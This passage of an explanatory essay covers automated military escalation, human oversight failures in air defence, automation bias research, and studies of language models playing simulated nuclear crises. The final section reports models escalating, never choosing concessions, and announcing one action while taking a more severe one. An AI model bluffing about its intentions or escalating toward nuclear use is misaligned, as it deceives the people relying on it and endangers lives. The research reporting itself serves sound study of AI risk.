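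Commanders have good reasons to impose such limits, including the wish to keep control that Horowitz described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Altmann and Sauer partly agreed, because a force whose weapons might destroy one another at machine speed has an incentive to keep people involved, but they doubted that this restraint would survive competition. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

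Automated escalation between armed forces would be harder to stop than a market crash. A trading pause applies to everyone, so no trader loses by obeying it. Either of two armed forces can end the loop by holding its fire, since the loop continues only if both sides respond. But if the attack is real, the side that stops may lose its forces. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that no authority above states can impose a halt on both. Military losses such as a sunk ship also can't be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices after the 2010 crash.

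*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an extreme scenario in which governments hand almost all military control to machines programmed with fixed "red lines". Each automated response crosses another of the other side's red lines, until a global war kills nearly everyone. Besides acting fast, the machines would have to keep supplying and rearming one another, and every government would have to fail to switch them off. The scenario is useful mainly as a warning against fixed red lines, because a rule that responds to each crossing with something more serious escalates by design.

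### Drones, air defence and cyber operations

Cyber operations come closest to the conditions in a financial market. Commands can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and Work said this was a field where delegating decisions to machines made sense. Automatically blocking hostile traffic poses little risk of escalation, but automatically attacking its apparent source could start a cycle of retaliation, possibly with the wrong country. The main physical limit is access, because a serious attack on a protected network usually depends on a way in that people have found beforehand. A program could therefore run out of prepared attacks, much as a ship runs out of missiles. AI that finds new weaknesses by itself would loosen this limit.

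Drones are already numerous enough for a large exchange of attacks. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016, and both sides in Ukraine now use drones in enormous quantities. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Ukraine's defence ministry on drones that can complete a mission without a link to the operator. But it distinguishes software that steers a drone, including on its final approach, from software that chooses what to attack. If a person still chooses the targets, the exchange moves at human speed.

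Air defence crews often have so little time that they already let machines fire. These systems can make fatal mistakes, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. But a mistake would become a flash war only if the other side also responded automatically. In the incidents on record, people have decided how to respond, often cautiously. In 2023, for example, Russian pilots harassed an American MQ-9 drone and forced it down in the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate by force.

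Nobody has publicly documented a case in which automated forces on two sides escalated a real conflict before people could intervene. This is only weak evidence that it could not happen, because opposing forces have rarely been in range of each other while both were permitted to fire automatically, and governments might keep an exchange in cyberspace secret. Horowitz thought there was too little evidence to assess empirically whether AI strengthens or weakens strategic stability.

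### How a clash could reach nuclear forces

A short exchange of conventional fire could make nuclear war more likely if it damaged nuclear forces or the systems they rely on. Altmann and Sauer listed missile launchers, command systems, antennas and sensors among the possible targets for swarms. They thought an attacker might have little confidence that swarms could disarm an enemy, but that the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. Automated cyberattacks could do similar harm if they spread into a network that also carries nuclear warnings.

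Suppose a clash begins with a glint of sunlight, lasts 26 seconds, and leaves a ship sinking and a warning satellite no longer transmitting. No machine has launched a nuclear weapon or had permission to. But the president, who joins the emergency conference some minutes later and might not know how the clash began, now has reason to think a major attack is under way. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an alarm that would almost certainly be false in calm times could then seem very likely to be real.

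A third party could deliberately trigger escalation between the two sides. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they called catalytic war. No catalytic nuclear war has happened. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argued that the idea deserves another look because AI could help outsiders attack warning systems or spread convincing falsehoods in a crisis. He conceded that hacking a nuclear command system was probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expected technology to make it easier.

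His main example involved no automation. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry broke the loop by replying that the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

Two automated systems might have no equivalent of that correction. A provocateur would need to fool only one of them, perhaps with a false radar track or a drone of uncertain origin. The exchange would then escalate if the gain was above 1 and die out if it was below 1. The provocateur could not know the gain in advance any better than the two sides could, so this would be an unreliable way to start a war on purpose, but both sides would still be at risk.

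### Wargames with human players

Because there are no real cases to study, researchers use wargames, in which people play the leaders of opposing states. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Players commanded forces that included autonomous and uncrewed systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

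This result gives the hypothesis only limited support. RAND described the work as exploratory, and it rested on a single game. People around a table also cannot play out thirty rounds in a minute, so someone has to decide what the simulated machines do to each other. The game is therefore much better evidence of how players respond to a fast clash than of how likely one is.

Players in RAND's game also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to signal resolve. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which works only if the other driver sees it. A rival cannot easily see a software setting, so the player may take on extra risk of an accident and get little deterrence in return. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between adversaries, especially signals meant to calm things down.

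Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later exercise on rules for uncrewed forces. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander at CNAS, designed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It was set in the South China Sea about six years in the future. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers had deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The participating experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own uncrewed systems even if China did not. Such rules could help even if only one side adopted them, because either side can reduce on its own how much each exchange escalates the conflict.

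Shugart was less hopeful about such rules once a crisis was fully under way. According to a summary of a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, the rules might then be ineffective, but uncrewed systems themselves could have a stabilising effect. The likely reason is that losing a drone kills nobody. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer cited other games in which uncrewed systems made players readier to use force in the first place. Both findings can be true, because drones may lead to more first uses of force but milder responses, at least while people choose the responses.

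Research on this question is at an early stage. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, contrasts Lin-Greenberg's findings with a report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which judged automated systems likely to cause escalation but offered no empirical cases. In Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an observer at a CNAS workshop recalled one participant's view that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined.

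Schneider has also run games about AI and escalation for several years, with players on both sides of an imagined conflict. The capabilities in her "May 2026" scenario seemed futuristic when she began, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Her most detailed published results come from a related game about cyberattacks on nuclear command, which she and two colleagues ran with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command, and some learned that their own was vulnerable.

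Players who feared their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which counts against the simplest version of "use or lose". The larger danger came from players with a cyber weapon, who became overconfident and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate launch authority or automate their response. Although they had time to deliberate, some chose an arrangement that would leave people less able to intervene later.

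## Can a person in the loop catch a machine's mistake in time?

A person who can intervene may still fail to, or may intervene wrongly. The best evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated weapons for decades and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread accurate data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft after the system's software wrongly reported incoming missiles.

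### Iran Air 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system, which links a radar to software for tracking and engaging targets, detected the airliner immediately. About seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles hit the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

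Aegis had tracked the plane correctly. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) drew on the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending the type of transponder code that airliners use. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter after two errors. A sailor checking transponder signals had aimed his equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. Later, when the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was losing height. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the ship's internal channel and was yelling by the end, although his own screen showed the plane climbing.

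The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the false reports might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which a sailor who was sure he faced an F-14 unconsciously distorted information that didn't fit. The crew had reasons to expect an F-14. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gun battle. They began by thinking an F-14 was likely, then ignored evidence that should have made them less sure.

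Rogers learned of a possible air threat three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had permission to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, but waited because his ship had detected no fighter radar. When one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, some sailors thought the plane was an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass. His decision was easier than Rogers's because he was not in the gun battle and the plane was not heading for him.

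Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because a climbing plane could still have attacked and Rogers had 30 seconds at most to absorb the report. Both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably. The American military was judging its own officers, so their verdict deserves less weight than the data tapes. The investigation also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

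The design of the displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. The correct altitude appeared only on small readouts at each console, so he depended on someone else to read it out. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen.

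The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several causes. Engineers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed without its crew knowing. The battery lacked one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in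 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on air defence for more than 35 years, describes how they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or had never known, that the batteries were in automatic mode. Switching to ready, the step commanders had added as a human check, triggered a launch from the first available launcher, which killed a US Navy F/A-18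 pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reached the same conclusion.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles in 30 days of war. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of its eleven engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the alarms, as with false warnings of nuclear attack in peacetime.

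The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, and it asked for operators to have more control. It also judged Patriot a substantial success against the Iraqi missiles, none of which caused any damage, so a slower and more cautious system might have led to deaths too.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down Soviet warheads at the edge of space, where software was unlikely to confuse them with friendly jets. The Army adopted the mode for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War and was overconfident afterward. By 2003 its officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

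*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, which makes automation bias partly a matter of training and policy. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, is poor advice, because the *Vincennes* crew should have believed their computer and the Patriot crews should have doubted theirs.

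### Why supervision is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), twenty years before the Patriot accidents. Writing mainly about factories and power stations, she observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. That usually includes taking over when the machine fails.

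Someone who only watches a machine gradually loses the skill to do its job, but needs more skill than usual in an emergency. The watcher also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel. A Patriot officer has no time to do so once a missile appears on the screen. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

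People also become less attentive when they watch for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand that occasionally jumped twice as far as usual, and found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for rare faults for much longer than half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Engineers could make the machine fail more often to keep people alert, but its operators would stop trusting it.

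Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if engineers installed a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people do, no person can verify those decisions as they happen. She called this "an impossible task". The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. To make fuller checking possible, the computer would have to work at a pace and by a method that a person could follow, even if this made it less efficient. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

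Better software helps but does not remove the problem. Suppose an operator reviews 100 classifications a day and the software gets one in a hundred wrong. The operator faces about one mistake a day and might catch 80 per cent of them, leaving 20 uncaught errors in every 10,000 cases. If better software gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the operator faces a mistake about every three months and might catch just 20 per cent, leaving 0.8 uncaught errors in every 10,000 cases. The second arrangement lets through 25 times fewer errors, but almost all of its safety comes from the software, so a government would be mistaken to keep describing the operator as its main safeguard.

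Bainbridge thought that the most reliable automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. Strauch (2017), a former accident investigator, reviewed later evidence and found that the problems she described remained unresolved. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, called an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and recommends that the military certify such systems before it awards a contract.

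### Experiments on trusting machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered once, and many then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI program, before answering again. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it, and deference levelled off among people who knew the most.

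This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers more trusting without making them more careful. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign it at random, so those who know a little about AI may also differ from others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 1999) shows how large the effect can be. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Those working without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, compared with 59 per cent for those whose aid failed to mention these events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid 65 per cent of the time, although they knew that the gauges were completely reliable.

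A machine's wrong suggestions can mislead experts too, though less than they mislead novices. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were free to ignore the suggestions, but when a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of the least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

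Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, by contrast, found no automation bias in three studies in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They showed participants the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. In two of the studies, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants, who may have been unusually wary. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

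Public experiments on military commanders are scarcer. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players acting as leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. One game cannot establish how real leaders would behave, but it is evidence against the assumption that people under pressure will always accept a machine's recommendations. Such a delay would be useful during a false alarm but dangerous during a real attack.

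People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the program do better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was.

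This result counts against the assumption that adding a person must make a decision safer. It matters less for nuclear warnings, because those experiments measured average performance, and the two possible errors in a launch decision differ greatly in severity. A reviewer who slightly lowered the system's average accuracy would still be worth having if he or she stopped a false alarm that would have started a war.

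### How long do people look at a target?

*'Lavender'*, a 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the interviews suggested that this was often just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking the target's sex would not catch most of those errors, because a civilian man whom the program had mistaken for a militant would pass.

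The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal requirements. The two accounts partly describe different things, the military's rules and what officers did in practice, and tired officers may not follow the rules. A quick final approval can also come after hours of earlier analysis. Outsiders cannot question Abraham's sources or inspect the military's records, so the dispute is unresolved.

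Reviews as short as 20 seconds would probably have been a choice, since an army could have allowed longer ones by assigning more people or accepting a slower campaign. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, they take about 12,300 hours, which forty analysts working eight-hour days could complete in under six weeks.

There is less American evidence. Ford's figures for Maven imply as little as 45 seconds per target. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the unit testing Maven correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while the software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are too old to describe current software, but they show that an army may speed up reviews while its human reviewers still judge targets better than the software does. The experiments suggest that a careful check helps most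 in that situation. The Pentagon's count of targets in the war with Iran does not show how long anyone spent on each.

People would give a nuclear launch far more attention than one target among thousands. But in a conventional war between nuclear powers, quick target reviews would add to the danger Ford described of striking command posts that also control nuclear weapons.

### Advice that shapes the options

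A reviewer can reject a bad target but will find it harder to notice an option the software never proposed. Generative AI makes this problem worse because it can write assessments of an adversary's intentions, describe how a crisis might unfold and draft possible responses, all in fluent prose.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Those who did were more likely to argue for that answer, and a later survey found that their own opinions had moved towards it. For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave writers story ideas from AI. Readers rated the resulting stories more highly,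 but the stories were also more alike. Military planners who all consulted the same program might likewise write plans that were better but more alike.

If a program often generated scenarios in which China responded to American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners in a crisis might come to think this likely, even though repeated outputs from one model are not independent evidence. The program's training data could also lead it to overstate the risk of escalation, because historians write more about crises that escalated than about those that officials quietly settled. If leaders raised their alert level in response to such a forecast, they could set off the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

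Summaries can also remove meaning. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American air strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, in a way that avoided casualties and signalled restraint. If a program summarised this as an Iranian missile attack on American forces, the summary would be accurate, but a president who read nothing else would miss the signal.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decision-making, argues that AI advice may bias leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations seem certain. It relies on behavioural theory and reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine, and does not measure the effect on leaders. The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. They think AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand how the other side sees a crisis and find opportunities for restraint. A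 program could, for example, list innocent explanations for a warning before anyone discussed a response. Both effects are plausible, and the same program could produce either, depending on what officials asked it and whether they had already made up their minds.

### Defences that cannot wait

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that some defences leave no time for human review. He made the argument during a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow its Claude AI models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic Over Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Michael imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to tell what to shoot at, while an automated defence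 would carry little risk because it would operate in space against "something that's trying to get you".

The two sides disagree about an earlier conversation on the same subject. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have permitted missile defence. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington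 Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a defence official describes a similar exchange, but says it concerned an intercontinental missile and took place at a meeting in January.

Without a record of the conversation, outsiders cannot tell what Amodei said. Michael's own account of the contract talks partly supports Anthropic. He said on the podcast that the company had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He complained that he could not predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years, so he wanted terms that allowed "all lawful use". Anthropic replied that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work, and the company said it would sue. Anthropic was, by both accounts, willing to let its models support missile defence,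 but the two sides still disagreed about other weapons and about who should set the limits.

Bainbridge would have agreed with Michael about speed. She thought that failures lasting only seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Patriot, Aegis and the Navy's Phalanx gun can already select and engage targets under defined conditions without a language model, and it is not obvious what one would add in 90 seconds.

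Michael's claim that the risk is low is more convincing for a warhead in space than for an object in crowded airspace. The false missile track of 2003 also looked like an attack on the people below it. An interceptor meant to hit missiles soon after they launch might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite. Even a correct shot could alarm a third country. Interceptors launched from Alaska at a North Korean missile could fly towards Russia, where radar operators in 1995 mistook a research rocket for a possible attack.

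The case for automatic interception does not extend to retaliation, because the two decisions have different deadlines and different costs.

| | Intercepting a missile | Retaliating against a country |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before the missile arrives | Hours or days later, if some forces and communications survive |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | A wasted interceptor, or the loss of an aircraft or satellite | Possibly a nuclear war |
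| Cost of waiting during a real attack | The missile may land | Some forces may be lost, but submarines at sea can still respond |
| What people can decide beforehand | Where the system may fire, at what, and how often | Which responses to prepare, but not whether a future warning is true |

An automatic defence could still influence a decision about retaliation. A president who heard that American interceptors had already fired might take this as confirmation of an attack, even though the interceptors had responded to the same warning the president had received. A senior defence official told the Post that Pentagon policy keeps a human in the loop on all decisions about using nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative replied that having a human in the loop was not enough, and asked how far AI would affect that person's decision.

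### When does a human check add safety?

To stop a machine's mistake, a person needs time to look, information that could expose the mistake, enough training to recognise it, and authority to act. Each is useless without the others, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of stopping a mistake = time × information × training × authority

Each term is the probability that a condition is met, given that the earlier ones are met. If all four are 90 per cent, the person will stop about 66 per cent of mistakes. If one falls to 20 per cent and the others stay at 90, the person will stop only about 15 per cent. The table applies these conditions to the two air-defence failures that involved a deliberate shot and to the false nuclear warning of June 1980.

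| Condition | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | NORAD, 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under four minutes, during a gun battle | About one minute | Several minutes, in peacetime |
| Information | Correct altitude on the consoles, but not on the captain's large screens | Little beyond the software's label | Separate sensor readings and displays |
| Training | Experienced crew, but a key officer did not check a crucial report | Training to trust the system | Regular practice in comparing sources |
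| Authority | The captain could hold fire | The crew could hold fire | Officers could reject the warning, but SAC's had to alert the bombers |

Having time to decide helps only if the person can use it. Rogers had almost four minutes, but he spent most of them concentrating on the gunboats. In a nuclear crisis, a president might likewise spend part of a seven-minute window on a conventional battle.

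To catch a machine's mistake, a person needs information from a source other than the machine's own conclusion. A second person looking at the same display adds little, and people who can hear one another may add nothing. Three other members of the *Vincennes* crew supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

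Training needs to cover the machine's mistakes as well as enemy attacks. The Tornado inquiry criticised instruction that had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and neglected false alarms. Simulators can help, but Bainbridge warned that they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, and thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to think for themselves.

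Operators must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but if the missile had been real, they might have died within a minute. Even Petrov, by his own account, received a reprimand. If commanders punish hesitation more severely than a mistaken shot, crews will learn to shoot. The system must also default to a safe action when nobody is sure. Hesitation by a Patriot operator prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

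## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

An officer can refuse advice from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it would help to know beforehand what the model tends to advise. There is no public record of a language model advising leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested models in simulated ones. They usually describe a confrontation, give the model a list of possible actions and record what it chooses. Models have often escalated in these experiments, but the same model can look cautious in one and reckless in another, depending heavily on how the experiment is designed.

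### The first simulations

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues set the pattern for later studies in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. Scores for these actions ranged from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for nuclear escalation, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which reused the design.

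All five models in the study escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes in a summary that most of the models produced some violent and nuclear actions, though these were rarer than peaceful ones. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model not trained on human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones people prefer.

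In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), these models also failed to respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

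### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, wanted longer games in which players could build a reputation and exploit it. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

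On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They moved simultaneously, so neither could see the other's choice first. Because the announcement and the action could differ, Payne could measure bluffing. He adapted the 30 options from Kahn's ladder. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, and the other 21 escalated from diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each option but not its place on his numerical scale.

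No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions. Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level moves, including those that were only signals. For the most serious moves the rate was lower, and Payne gives it as both 14 and 18 per cent.

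The announcements also became less reliable as the conflict escalated. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt. A leader who learned to trust such a player early in a crisis would have been misled later, when the announcements mattered most.

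GPT-5.2 escalated much more often when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was the most restrained of the three models. In 17 per cent of these games it reached the level that Payne classed as tactical nuclear use, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent. In one game over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

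Those percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight appearances with a deadline. If it were equally likely to cross the threshold in both kinds of game, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, or about twice in a hundred excluding the game it played against itself. The difference is probably real, but its cause is less clear.

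Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. The games with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the player's government faced violent overthrow. In another, the instructions warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stakes or the instructions as much as to the deadline. Payne mentions that it held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

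Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule about accidents. Whenever a player made a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only that player would know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of battlefield nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

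Payne set the accident rate himself, so the number of accidents doesn't indicate how often real ones would happen. But the two cases show a weakness in GPT-5.2's restraint. Both times it deliberately stopped short of all-out war, but so close to it that a single accident was enough to cause it.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

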